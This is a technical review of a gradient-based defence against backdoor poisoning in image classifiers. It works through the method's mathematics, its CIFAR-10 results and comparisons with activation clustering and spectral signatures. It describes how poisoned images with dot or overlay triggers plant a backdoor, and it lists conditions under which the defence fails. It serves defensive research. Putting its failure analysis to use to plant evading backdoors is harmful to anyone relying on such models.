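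There is good evidence for the first part, at least for small triggers. Gu and colleagues found filters in their digit network that appeared to respond only to the trigger. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of repair methods, describes a similar result from pruning research, where only triggered images activated a small group of filters in the last convolutional layer. In *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a small square on traffic signs greatly increased the largest activation in that layer.

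Two papers on pruning support the second part. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) uses each filter's weights to calculate an upper limit on how fast the filter's output can change with its input. The filters that reacted most to the trigger usually had high limits. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (2024) found that trigger neurons tend to have strong connections to trigger neurons in the previous layer, which amplifies their response.

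However, trigger neurons are not as distinct from other neurons as the hypothesis suggests. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, filters do not fall into two separate clusters, which makes it hard to remove a backdoor by pruning. A difference of degree may still be enough for Chan and Ong's purpose. If clean images activate the trigger neurons only weakly or rarely, the gradients of those images contain less of the poison signal.

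### From weights to input gradients

The chain rule connects these neurons to the input gradient. Let xᵢ be one pixel value. Neuron j in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant,

aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ + bⱼ

and passes on g(aⱼ), where g is the activation function. Neuron l in the second layer receives a weighted sum of these outputs, with weights vⱼₗ. The derivation has three steps.

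1. The pixel affects the loss E only through the first-layer neurons, and aⱼ changes at the rate wᵢⱼ when the pixel changes. So ∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × ∂E/∂aⱼ.
2. Neuron j affects the loss only through the second layer. If δₗ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the sum that neuron l receives, then ∂E/∂aⱼ = g′(aⱼ) × Σₗ δₗ vⱼₗ.
3. Substituting the second expression into the first gives

∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ g′(aⱼ) Σₗ δₗ vⱼₗ

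Chan and Ong assume the common activation function ReLU, which returns its input a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. Its derivative g′ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so when a clean image does not activate the trigger neurons, their weights contribute nothing to the sum.

In a deeper network, one repeats the second step for each layer. The gradient at a pixel is then a sum over all paths that pass only through active neurons from that pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, multiplied by the derivative of the loss at the output. Strong connections between trigger neurons in successive layers, as in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, make these products larger.

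### A network with three neurons

Chan and Ong illustrate the hypothesis with a small classifier for two classes, −1 and +1. Each image has 101 values. The first is where the trigger is placed, and in clean images it is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 are ordinary features, which also have a standard deviation of 1 but have a mean of −0.3 in one class and +0.3 in the other.

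One such feature says little about the class. The average of all 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign is correct for 99.9% of clean images. The network uses this average in its first two neurons:

- Neuron 1 computes minus the average of the ordinary features and has an output weight of −1.
- Neuron 2 computes the average of the ordinary features and has an output weight of 1.
- Neuron 3 computes (x₁ − c) / 100, where c is a threshold, and has an output weight of w.

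The sign of the output is the predicted class. Without neuron 3, the output is simply the average of the ordinary features.

The attacker takes images of class −1, sets the first value to c + 1, and labels them +1. The images' ordinary features still push the output to about −0.3. Neuron 3 has a value of 1/100, so it adds w/100 to the output, where w is its output weight. The output for a typical image becomes positive only if w is greater than 30, while the other neurons have output weights of −1 and 1. If w were 30, the backdoor would work on half of the poisoned images. To work on 99.9% of them, w must be about 60.

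The formula now gives the gradient of the output for each kind of image.

| Image | Active neurons | Gradient at the trigger | Gradient at each ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, class −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Clean, class +1 | 2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned | 1 and 3 | Over 0.30 | 0.01 |

For a poisoned image, the gradient is more than 30 times as large at the trigger as at an ordinary feature. The required weight grows with the square root of the number of features if each feature is just informative enough for 99.9% accuracy. With 3,072 features, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the weight would have to exceed 166.

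The large output weight partly results from how Chan and Ong scaled the network. If neuron 3 computed x₁ − c without dividing by 100, its output weight would only have to exceed 0.3, which is less than neuron 2's output weight of 1. The gradient at the trigger would be the same, because it depends on the product of the neuron's input and output weights. A trigger neuron therefore need not have unusually large weights in any particular layer.

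The gradient at the trigger is large mainly because one value has to outweigh 100 others. If the trigger instead raised 100 values by 1 each, a gradient of just over 0.003 at each could be enough, which is less than the 0.01 at an ordinary feature. A defender looking for the pixels with the largest gradients would then find the ordinary features. A defence against large triggers has to use the whole pattern of gradients.

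### The poison signal as an eigenvector

Chan and Ong describe the input gradients of all images labelled as the target class with a simple statistical model:

z = θμ + g

Here z is the gradient of one image, written as a list of n numbers, and μ is the poison signal. The variable θ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The mean of θ is ε, the share of poisoned images among those labelled as the target class. The last term, g, is isotropic Gaussian noise, with a mean of zero and the same variance, η, in every direction.

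The defender can observe z but not θ, μ or g. The solution is to compute the second-moment matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over all images. Each entry of zzᵀ is the product of two of the gradient's values, so Σ records which values tend to be large together. Expanding the product gives

E[zzᵀ] = E[θ²] μμᵀ + E[θ] (μE[g]ᵀ + E[g]μᵀ) + E[ggᵀ]

The mean of θ² is ε because θ is always 0 or 1. The middle term disappears because the noise has a mean of zero. The last term is η times the identity matrix I, so

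Σ = εμμᵀ + ηI

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Multiplying Σ by μ gives

Σμ = εμ(μᵀμ) + ημ = (ε‖μ‖² + η)μ

where ‖μ‖ is the norm of μ, its ordinary length. So μ is an eigenvector with the eigenvalue ε‖μ‖² + η. For any vector v at right angles to μ, μᵀv is zero and Σv = ηv, so all other eigenvalues are η. As long as there are some poisoned images and the signal is not zero, μ has the largest eigenvalue. The defender can therefore recover its direction without knowing which images are poisoned.

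In practice, the defender computes one gradient for each image with a given label, divides each gradient by its length, and puts the results in a matrix with one row per image. The first right singular vector of this matrix is the top eigenvector of the estimated Σ, so the defender doesn't have to calculate Σ itself. The vector gives the signal's direction but not its sign, because −μ is an equally good solution. Light and dark areas may therefore come out reversed.

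Dividing by the length matters because the model is already confident about most of its training images. In the earlier example with two pixels, a triggered ship labelled "frog" had a loss of 0.05 and a weak gradient. Without normalisation, a few difficult clean images could outweigh hundreds of poisoned ones. However, normalisation also enlarges gradients that are mostly noise.

Clean images of one class may also share an average gradient, which would violate the assumption that the noise has a mean of zero. Chan and Ong suggest subtracting the average gradient of all images with the target label, though their printed algorithms omit this step. This average includes poisoned images, so subtracting it removes some of the signal. The signal's contribution to the eigenvalue falls from ε‖μ‖² to ε(1 − ε)‖μ‖², a loss of only 9% when 9% of the images are poisoned.

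### Why the trigger can have any size

Suppose 500 of the 5,500 images labelled "frog" are poisoned, as in Chan and Ong's main experiments, so the poisoned fraction ε is 0.091. Each gradient has 3,072 values and a length of 1, and the signal has a norm of 0.3. The signal adds 0.091 × 0.3² = 0.0082 to the top eigenvalue. Because the gradients have unit length, all 3,072 eigenvalues add up to 1, which leaves about 0.00032 for each of the others. The top eigenvalue is 0.0082 + 0.0003 = 0.0085, about 26 times as large as each of the others.

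This calculation uses the norm of the signal but not the number of pixels it covers, so the top eigenvalue is the same whether the signal is spread across the image or concentrated in one pixel. If the signal is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, as a uniform overlay might produce, it is 0.0054 at each value. The noise at each value has a standard deviation of 0.018, more than three times as much, so the signal isn't visible in a single gradient. A signal with the same norm concentrated in the three colour values of one pixel is 0.17 at each value and stands out clearly.

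The faint version is still recoverable because the noise largely averages out across the poisoned images. If the defender knew which 500 images were poisoned and averaged their gradients, the signal would keep its norm of 0.3, while the noise's norm would shrink from almost 1 to about 0.04. Under the model's assumptions, SVD comes almost as close to the true direction even if the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

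The theorem does not specify how trigger size affects the signal's norm, which depends on the network. The norm can be roughly estimated from measurements by Chan and Ong, who used the base class as the label in the loss and projected the gradients of poisoned images onto the direction extracted from them. If the model is correct, the average projection equals the signal's norm. This average ranged from 0.09 to 0.35 for the nine overlay triggers and from 0.28 to 0.83 for the nine dot triggers. The table applies the formula to several of these values, assuming 500 poisoned images.

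| Trigger | Signal norm | Top eigenvalue divided by the others |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest overlay | 0.09 | 3.4 |
| Median overlay | 0.30 | 26 |
| Median dot | 0.54 | 85 |
| Strongest dot | 0.83 | About 200 |

The method therefore does not need a small trigger, but a dot usually gives a stronger signal than an overlay at 20% opacity. Similarly, in the three-neuron network, the signal's norm after normalisation is at least 0.95 if the trigger is one value, but may be as low as 0.29 if it is spread over 100 values.

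For the weakest overlay, the margin is small because even pure noise has unequal eigenvalues in a finite sample. With 5,500 images of 3,072 values each, the largest noise eigenvalue would be about three times the average. Having fewer poisoned images also reduces the margin. With a signal norm of 0.3 but only 50 poisoned images, the top eigenvalue would be 3.7 times the others.

The trigger must also be in the same place in every image. If the attacker used ten non-overlapping positions, with 50 images each, the signal would split into ten separate directions. The ratio would fall from 26 to about 3.5, whatever the size of the trigger.

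SVD has an advantage over a simple average because it works even if the signal has different signs in different images. The derivation uses only θ², so its result is the same if θ is 1 for half of the poisoned images and −1 for the other half. In an average, the signal would then cancel completely. Such cancellation may have occurred in Chan and Ong's experiments. With the target class as the label, the average projection was only 0.005 for one overlay and 0.012 for another, yet the defence identified the target class both times.

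### The limits of the clustering guarantee

Once the defender has the direction, they can project each image's gradient onto it. According to the model, clean images should have projections near 0 and poisoned images projections near ‖μ‖. Chan and Ong prove a limit on how many images this method misclassifies. For N images and any number t between 0 and 1,

errors ≤ c₂Nt × (1/‖μ‖ + η/(ε‖μ‖³))

with a probability of at least

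1 − 2n × exp(−c₁Nt² × s/(1 + s)), where s = ε‖μ‖² + η

The paper does not specify the positive constants c₁ and c₂. The proof first uses a result about sums of random matrices to bound the difference between the estimated Σ and the true one. It then uses the Davis–Kahan theorem to bound how far this difference can turn the top eigenvector. This second bound is inversely proportional to the gap ε‖μ‖² between the top eigenvalue and the others, so a stronger signal makes the eigenvector's direction more stable. Finally, the proof adds up the resulting changes in all the projections and counts each change of 1, relative to the signal's norm, as an error.

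Chan and Ong point out that the error bound approaches zero as the signal's norm grows to infinity. But the theorem also assumes that every gradient has norm 1. The signal is the average gradient of the poisoned images, so its norm cannot exceed 1, and the bound can never approach zero in this way.

In the worked example, with both constants set to 1, the theorem allows up to 19,000 × t errors. A smaller t reduces this number but also reduces the guaranteed probability that the bound holds. That probability is above zero only if t is greater than about 0.43, and the theorem then allows 8,300 errors among 5,500 images. Even with the largest possible signal norm of 1, it would allow about 760. A defender who flagged nothing would make only 500 errors, one for each poisoned image.

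Realistic constants are unlikely to help. The second edition of Vershynin's *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025), a textbook that Chan and Ong cite, gives a version of the Davis–Kahan theorem with a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. Chan and Ong write 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, probably because they inverted the exponent. This factor is part of c₂, so the correct value would make the limit on errors nearly three times as high as in the example.

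The textbook also contains a similar clustering theorem that avoids the problem with the norm. Its model has the same form, z = θμ + g, but θ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise g has a variance of 1 in every direction. The norm of μ therefore measures the signal relative to the noise and has no upper limit. Vershynin states that if this norm and the number of points per dimension both exceed some constant, then with a probability of at least 99%, the method misclassifies at most 1% of the points.

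In these units, the signal in the example has a norm of about 17, which is much more encouraging than 0.3. The condition on the number of points is harder to satisfy for larger images. The example has 1.8 images for each of the 3,072 values. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so a class of 1,000 of them would have fewer than 0.01 images per value. The method might still work with a strong signal, but this theorem would probably not apply.

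Chan and Ong's proof also leaves out the noise in each gradient's projection onto the true signal, treating the projection as exactly equal to its expected value. In the example, this omission would hardly matter if the noise were isotropic. The projections would have a standard deviation of 0.018, so a cut-off at 0.15 would be more than eight standard deviations from the mean of each group, and the filter would make practically no errors.

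On real gradients, the filter performed worse than the model predicts but far better than the theorem guarantees. In the experiments with overlay triggers, it missed between 4% and 13% of the poisoned images. One likely reason it performed worse than predicted is that the signal is stronger in some images than in others, whereas μ is the same for every poisoned image in the model. Another is that the gradients of clean images are not isotropic noise.

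### Patterns in the gradients of clean images

Research on adversarial examples had already cast doubt on the assumption of isotropic noise. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took many images and found the direction of the smallest change that would make the image classifier CaffeNet classify each one differently. This is essentially the direction of an input gradient. They put these directions into a matrix and computed its singular values, which fell much faster than they would have for isotropic noise. Most of the directions therefore lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images.

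Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed almost the same matrix as Chan and Ong, built from unit-length gradients, but for classifiers without a backdoor. They proved that when a few eigenvalues account for much of the total, the corresponding eigenvectors are directions along which many gradients have a substantial component. If the classifier is also smooth enough, small changes in those directions can alter its predictions for many images. The top eigenvector for a clean model can therefore act much like a trigger, although no attacker planted it.

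Such a direction can hide the poison signal. In the worked example, the top eigenvalue is 0.0085, so the signal's direction accounts for less than 1% of the total. If clean images share a direction that accounts for 2%, SVD returns that direction first. The poison signal may still be the second or third singular vector, but Chan and Ong use only the first.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) includes an extreme case of this problem. Its defence works on learned representations, but the mathematics is the same. The clean data vary very little in the direction of the poisoned data and a great deal in all other directions. As this other variation grows, the direction in which the combined data vary most can become arbitrarily close to perpendicular to the poisoned direction. A defender who looks only at the direction of most variation would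 miss the poisoned data, even though they are clearly separated from the clean data.

The remedy in that paper is to whiten the data first, rescaling them so that the clean data vary equally in every direction. The defender has to estimate the clean data's variation with a method that poisoned examples cannot easily distort. Ordinary whitening fails because it also rescales the variation that the poisoned examples cause, so no direction stands out. Whitening might also make the isotropic model more realistic for input gradients, but Chan and Ong did not try it. With 3,072 values per gradient and about 5,000 clean images per class, the clean variation would also be hard to estimate.

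### What the extracted signals look like

The theory does not guarantee that the top direction is the trigger, so Chan and Ong's pictures of the extracted signals are important evidence. They show the gradients of individual images for one overlay attack, in which the attacker labelled cats as dogs. The poisoned and clean gradients both look like noise, and the trigger is not visible in either. This fits the calculation that an overlay's signal is weaker than the noise at each pixel.

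They then show the first singular vector for each of their 18 backdoored models. When they computed it from all images labelled as the target class, it resembled the trigger in position and content. For overlay triggers, parts of the superimposed photograph were recognisable, and for dot triggers the vector was concentrated at the trigger's position. When they left out the poisoned images and recomputed the vector on the same model, it no longer resembled the trigger.

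The comparison supports the hypothesis that the trigger neurons are mostly inactive on clean images. Both calculations used the same model weights, so the trigger pattern must have come from the gradients of the poisoned images. The comparison also partly answers the objection about clean gradients. The poison signal dominated the first singular vector in these models despite any directions the clean images shared, whether the trigger covered one pixel or the whole image.

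The evidence is limited to networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the base class poisoned, and Chan and Ong judged the resemblance only by eye. Judging by eye is easy for a dot but less reliable for a faint photograph, especially when the viewer already knows what to look for. Chan and Ong knew the real triggers, so they could have measured the similarity directly. The best comparison would probably be with the average change that the trigger makes at each pixel, m(p − x), because the network learns from that change and never sees the pattern p on its own.

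## Flagging poisoned classes and images and retraining the model

SVD returns a direction for every class, including the clean ones, so a defender cannot tell from the directions alone which class the attacker targeted. Chan and Ong use the projections onto these directions to find the target class, the base class and the poisoned images. They then retrain the model to ignore the trigger.

They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 with nine pairs of target and base class. For each pair, they poisoned 10% of the base class and trained their main network, ResNet18, once with a dot trigger of random colour and position and once with an overlay trigger, for a total of 18 runs. They also ran the attacks with 5% of the base class poisoned, and on a second network, VGG19.

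### Finding the target class

For each class, the defender computes the input gradients of all images with that label, using the same label in the loss, and then does the following:

1. Scale each gradient to a length of 1 and compute the first right singular vector for the class.
2. Project every gradient onto this vector, which gives one number per image.
3. Fit two bell curves to these numbers (a Gaussian mixture model) and assign each image to the curve that fits it better.
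4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the two clusters. This is, roughly, how far one would have to move the numbers in one cluster to turn it into the other.
5. Take the class with the largest distance, divide that distance by the mean for the other classes, and flag the class if the result exceeds a threshold τ.

In a clean class, the mixture model still splits the projections into two clusters, but these should be similar and about the same size. In the target class, the poisoned images should form a separate cluster.

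Chan and Ong report that this step found the target class in all 18 runs. The target class had the largest distance every time, but the margin varied greatly, as these five runs show.

| Target and base class | Trigger | Distance for the target class | Largest distance for another class | Target class divided by the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, car | Dot | 0.248 | 0.0033 | 104 |
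| Frog, ship | Overlay | 0.103 | 0.0186 | 24 |
| Bird, truck | Overlay | 0.0156 | 0.0096 | 5.0 |
| Frog, ship | Dot | 0.0462 | 0.0227 | 2.4 |
| Dog, car | Overlay | 0.00365 | 0.00360 | 1.4 |

In the last run, the target class had the largest distance by about 1%. Its distance was only 1.4 times the mean of the other classes, and no useful threshold would flag such a small difference. Some class always has the largest distance, even in a clean dataset, so ranking first shows that a class is poisoned only if the defender already knows that the dataset contains a backdoor.

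Chan and Ong give no value for τ and did not run the method on an unpoisoned dataset. The unaffected classes in their runs roughly indicate how high τ would have to be. In the dot attack on birds and trucks, the airplane class was neither the target nor the base class, yet its distance was 2.7 times the mean of the other eight non-target classes. A threshold of 3 would avoid that false alarm and flag the target class in 16 of the 18 runs, missing one overlay attack and one dot attack. That is a good result, but it depends on choosing the threshold after seeing the data.

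If the defender went on to the next steps after a false alarm, the mixture model would split a clean class into two groups, and the defence would treat the smaller group as poisoned. On CIFAR-10, this could give up to 2,500 correctly labelled images a false label.

The weak result for dogs and cars probably comes from the label used in the loss. The defender does not yet know the base class, so this step has to use the label "dog". With that label, the average projection of the poisoned images was only 0.012, compared with 0.093 for the label "car". A defender could repeat the search with every other label for every class, but Chan and Ong did not try this. On CIFAR-10, it would take 100 decompositions instead of 10.

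The base class came second in seven of the nine overlay runs and four of the nine dot runs. By chance, this would happen in about one of nine runs. Clean base-class images possibly contain a weak trace of the signal, because adding the trigger to a clean ship would raise the loss for "ship". An overlay may activate the trigger neurons on such images more easily than a dot, since parts of a faint photograph can resemble ordinary image content.

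### Finding the base class and the poisoned images

To find the base class, the defender tries each of the other nine labels in the loss for the poisoned images. For each label, they recompute the gradients, extract a new singular vector and average the gradients' projections onto it. The label with the largest absolute average is the base class. As in the earlier example with two pixels, the trigger should account for more of the gradient with this label than with the other eight.

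This worked in all 18 runs, though in four of them the base class led the next candidate by less than 10%. In one of those four, with the overlay on airplanes labelled as birds, the average was 0.321 for "airplane" and 0.299 for "truck".

The defender then returns to all images with the target label, computes their gradients with the base class as the label, and clusters the projections as before. The defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. The table shows the average and range of the results with each label over nine runs.

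| Trigger | Label in the loss | Sensitivity | Range of sensitivity | Range of specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlay | Target class | 77.5% | 61.6–94.2% | 85.3–99.8% |
| Overlay | Base class | 93.0% | 87.4–96.0% | 97.5–99.7% |
| Dot | Target class | 85.6% | 67.0–99.2% | 89.8–99.1% |
| Dot | Base class | 94.8% | 84.4–100% | 96.8–99.9% |

With the base class as the label, the filter worked almost as well for a faint pattern over the whole image as for a single pixel. Sensitivity was lowest in a dot attack on airplanes labelled as birds, where the filter missed 78 of the 500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 160 of the 5,000 clean birds.

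The printed procedure is circular, because the search for the base class needs the poisoned images and the filter that finds those images needs the base class. One solution is to filter once with the target label, use the flagged images to find the base class, and then filter again. This should usually work, since even the weaker first filter mostly flags poisoned images. For the dog and car overlay, however, the first filter flagged 308 poisoned images and about 735 clean dog images, so about 70% of the images used to find the base class would have been clean. Chan and Ong do not state whether their averages come from filtered images or from the images they knew to be poisoned. If they used the latter, their perfect record in finding the base class overstates how reliably the method finds it.

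### Adding the signal and retraining

The repair changes the training set in two ways. First, the defender relabels the flagged images with their base class, so triggered ships labeled "frog" are now labeled "ship". Second, the defender adds the poison signal to all images outside the target class without changing their labels. Neural Cleanse's unlearning is similar, but puts its reconstructed trigger on only a fifth of the images.

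The defender extracts the signal again for each class y, this time from the flagged images alone, because Chan and Ong found that it then resembles the trigger more closely. They use y as the label in the loss. With the target class as the label, the signal might include real features of frogs, and the model would learn to ignore those too. Each image x in class y then becomes

x′ = clip(x + ρ × v_y)

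where v_y is the singular vector, ρ is 500, and "clip" keeps the result within the permitted range of pixel values.

The same ρ can suit both trigger sizes, so the defender does not have to know which one the attacker used. If v_y is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each entry is 0.018, and every pixel value changes by about 9 on a scale of 0 to 255, which resembles a faint overlay. If v_y is concentrated in the three colour values of one pixel, each entry is 0.58, and the change of 289 pushes the pixel to the end of its range, which resembles a dot.

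The printed algorithms leave two details to the implementer. SVD does not determine the sign of v_y, so adding v_y to the images could apply the negative of the trigger. Since the gradient points towards a higher loss for the label y, and therefore towards a stronger trigger, the right sign should make the average projection positive. The main algorithm also builds the new training set from the original data instead of the filtered data, so the implementer should check that the flagged images do not return with their false labels.

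After these changes, Chan and Ong retrained each backdoored model for one epoch. The table shows the accuracy on base-class test images that contain the trigger. The poison ratios are shares of the base class, and the last column gives the largest drop in accuracy on clean images, in percentage points.

| Network and poison ratio | Trigger | Before | After | Average after | Largest loss on clean images |
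|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10% | Overlay | 1.2–16.6% | 87.8–97.6% | 93.7% | 1.0 |
| ResNet18, 10% | Dot | 0.4–3.0% | 81.4–98.2% | 92.1% | 0.7 |
| ResNet18, 5% | Overlay | 5.0–49.0% | 80.0–96.3% | 90.8% | 0.8 |
| ResNet18, 5% | Dot | 0.3–8.2% | 87.9–97.7% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| VGG19, 10% | Overlay | 4.5–48.9% | 74.5–96.1% | 87.9% | 1.4 |
| VGG19, 10% | Dot | 0.2–6.5% | 73.5–97.6% | 89.6% | 0.6 |

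Neither trigger size was consistently easier to neutralise. The defence worked slightly better against overlays in the main experiment and slightly worse in the other two. The overlays were also weaker attacks to begin with. At a poison ratio of 5%, the backdoored model still classified almost half of the triggered images correctly in two of the nine overlay runs.

Some of the remaining errors are unrelated to the trigger. In the main overlay experiment, the three lowest results after the repair were all for base-class images of cats or dogs, which classifiers often confuse. Chan and Ong do not report the clean accuracy of each base class, so it is hard to know how much accuracy the repair should have recovered. Confusion between similar animals can't explain the lowest VGG19 result, though, because the base class was "car" and the target class was "cat". The repaired model in that run still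 misclassified more than a quarter of the triggered cars.

The experiments also do not separate the effect of relabelling from that of the added signal. In an average overlay run, the filter finds 465 of the 500 poisoned images, so after relabelling, the training set contains 465 images that have the attacker's real trigger with the correct label and only 35 that have it with the false one. Relabelling alone might remove much of the backdoor, in which case the added signal would matter less than its role in the method suggests.

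### Activation clustering

One of the two older defences that Chan and Ong used for comparison also splits each class in two, but it uses a late layer of the network instead of the input. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) observe that the network classifies a clean frog as a frog because of the frog's features, but classifies a triggered ship as a frog because of the ship's features and the trigger. The values in the last hidden layer should therefore differ, even though the prediction is the same.

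The defender records these values for every training image, reduces them to ten dimensions, and applies k-means clustering to each class. K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups, here two, so that each point is close to the centre of its group. It always returns two groups, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The paper proposes three tests:

- **Relative size.** A clean class tends to split into two groups of similar size, while in a poisoned class the smaller group contains roughly the share of images that the attacker poisoned.
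- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two groups fit the data, and should be higher for a poisoned class.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious group and uses it to classify that group. Clean images should mostly receive their own label, and poisoned images the label of the base class.

The third test worked best. For each group, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues divided the number of images that received their own label by the number that received the most common other label. The ratio was between 0 and 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This test could help with the missing threshold in Chan and Ong's method because it checks whether the flagged images are mislabelled. It also identifies the base class, but it requires training another model.

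On MNIST, with 10% of each target class poisoned, activation clustering correctly classified 99.97% of the images as poisoned or clean. Clustering the raw images was only 58.6% accurate. Activation clustering also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether k-means would separate the digits instead of the poisoned images. They suggest that classification doesn't require a network to learn differences within a class, so these differences should hardly appear in the last layer.

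On CIFAR-10, Chan and Ong got much worse results with activation clustering. The table gives its sensitivity and specificity for the same 18 attacks.

| Target and base class | Overlay: sensitivity, specificity | Dot: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 46.6%, 70.7% | 80.0%, 71.7% |
| Frog, ship | 96.2%, 73.4% | 92.0%, 65.3% |
| Cat, car | 93.4%, 99.8% | 97.4%, 99.4% |
| Bird, airplane | 13.0%, 50.6% | 25.4%, 53.4% |
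| Deer, horse | 70.8%, 72.4% | 92.4%, 85.8% |
| Bird, truck | 79.8%, 68.4% | 44.6%, 59.7% |
| Horse, cat | 6.4%, 59.2% | 97.2%, 72.3% |
| Cat, dog | 45.2%, 50.0% | 59.0%, 64.9% |
| Dog, car | 94.2%, 99.8% | 91.0%, 99.7% |

The average sensitivity was 61% for overlays and 75% for dots, so the larger, fainter trigger was harder to detect. But the pair of classes often mattered more than the trigger. Activation clustering worked well for cats and cars with both triggers and failed for birds and airplanes with both. With the overlay on airplanes, 87% of the poisoned images ended up in the same group as half of the clean birds. K-means grouped most of the poisoned images together, but it split the class along some difference between birds.

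Chan and Ong suspect that activation clustering fails because some CIFAR-10 classes look alike, so that a triggered dog and a clean cat produce similar values in the last layer. This fits the results for cats and dogs but does not explain those for birds and trucks, which look nothing alike. Their filter was much more consistent, though activation clustering did slightly better in both respects for the dog and car overlay.

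Guo and colleagues also describe activation clustering as reliable for clearly visible triggers and poor at separating subtle ones. A single-pixel trigger is hard to classify as visible or subtle, because it is fully opaque but few people would notice it.

### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* is closer to Chan and Ong's method because it also uses SVD. For each class, the defender takes every image's values in a late layer, subtracts the class average, and computes the first right singular vector. An image's outlier score is its squared projection onto this vector. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch.

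The defender has to decide in advance how many images to remove. The method removes 1.5 × ε images from every class, where ε is an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. Chan and Ong state that the method also requires the target class, but the printed algorithm doesn't, because it treats all classes alike. It therefore discards clean data. If the attacker has added 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and ε is set to 500, the method removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 7,000 of these 7,500 images are clean. In the original experiments, losing this clean data had little effect on accuracy.

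Those experiments used small triggers, either a pixel or an X or L shape. With 500 poisoned images, the filter left at most seven in the training set in the main ResNet results. With 250, it left 57 in one case, but the new network assigned only 2.0% of the triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. A filter therefore does not have to catch every poisoned image for the backdoor to disappear, at least when the defender trains a new network.

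Chan and Ong compared the final attack success rates of their method and spectral signatures for the nine dot triggers at a poison ratio of 10% of the base class. The average was 2.5% for their method and 2.0% for spectral signatures. Their method had the lower rate for six pairs, spectral signatures had the lower rate for two, and the methods tied for one.

These small percentages need a comparison with a clean network. Tran, Li and Madry found that a network trained on clean data already assigned up to 8% of the triggered images to the target class for one pair, probably because it confused dogs with cats. Rates of 5% to 7% for those two animals may therefore contain no trace of a backdoor. The more telling cases are the two in which spectral signatures did better:

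| Target and base class | Chan and Ong's method | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, car | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| Horse, cat | 6.1% | 0.7% |

For both pairs, the rates after spectral signatures are close to those of clean networks in the original paper, so Chan and Ong's retraining probably left part of the backdoor in place. Unlike spectral signatures, their method does not require the defender to estimate the number of poisoned images, and one epoch of retraining takes much less computation than training a new network. For dots, the comparison provides no evidence that input gradients work better than the values in a late layer.

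They did not publish the same comparison for overlays, where it would have been more useful. Activation clustering uses similar values from a late layer and did worse on overlays than on dots, so spectral signatures may too. This is only a guess, because the two methods select images differently.

### Attacks outside the tests

Chan and Ong tested only one-pixel and whole-image triggers, each at a single opacity. A medium-sized patch would probably also produce a usable signal, because the theory does not depend on the number of pixels. However, an opaque patch can hide much of the object, so the relabelled image may no longer show the object named by its new label. A fainter overlay is more worrying, because some signals were already weak at 20% opacity.

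They also used a single base class in every attack, whereas many attackers take images from all classes. The defence cannot handle this because it gives all flagged images the same label. If an attacker poisoned equal numbers of images from nine base classes, eight out of nine relabelled images would still have a wrong label. The defender could instead remove the flagged images or give each one the model's second most likely class, but there are no published results for either option with this method.

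Chan and Ong's filter could also fail if a larger share of the images were poisoned, because it assumes that poisoned images are a minority of their class. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) points out that activation clustering relies on the same assumption. It held in Chan and Ong's tests, where only 9% of the images with the target label were poisoned. Later researchers often poison 10% of the whole training set, which on CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, about as many as the clean images in the target class. The smaller cluster could then easily be the clean one, in which case the defence would relabel the clean frogs as ships and keep the triggered ships as frogs.

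One way around this is to blur the images in each cluster and check whether the model's predictions change, as another defence in the same paper does. This should work well for a dot, which blurring largely removes, but probably less well for an overlay, because a blurred photograph is still a recognisable pattern over the whole image.

Clean-label attacks make the procedure fail at a different step. They have no separate base class, but the search would still return one, and the defence would then mislabel correctly labelled images. If the trigger differs from image to image, the gradients may have no common direction. Abbasi and colleagues report that older methods for cleaning training sets work against many patch attacks but do poorly against these varying triggers.

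### Later work on filtering with gradients

There seems to be no published independent test of Chan and Ong's whole procedure. Two surveys, *Backdoor Learning* (2020) and *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025), summarise the idea without rerunning the method. The evidence for it therefore still comes from one paper, one dataset and two networks, although researchers have examined closely related ideas in several later methods.

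Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, clustered saliency maps instead of raw gradients. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes one class's score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share. They compared the maps with a variant of the Wasserstein distance that ignores shifts and rotations. Two images with the same trigger in different places can therefore count as similar, whereas in Chan and Ong's method different positions split the signal.

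Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel yellow-green sticker, placed at random near the middle of GTSRB images. They assumed the defender already knew which class was suspicious. The attack success rate was 100% in every row of the table.

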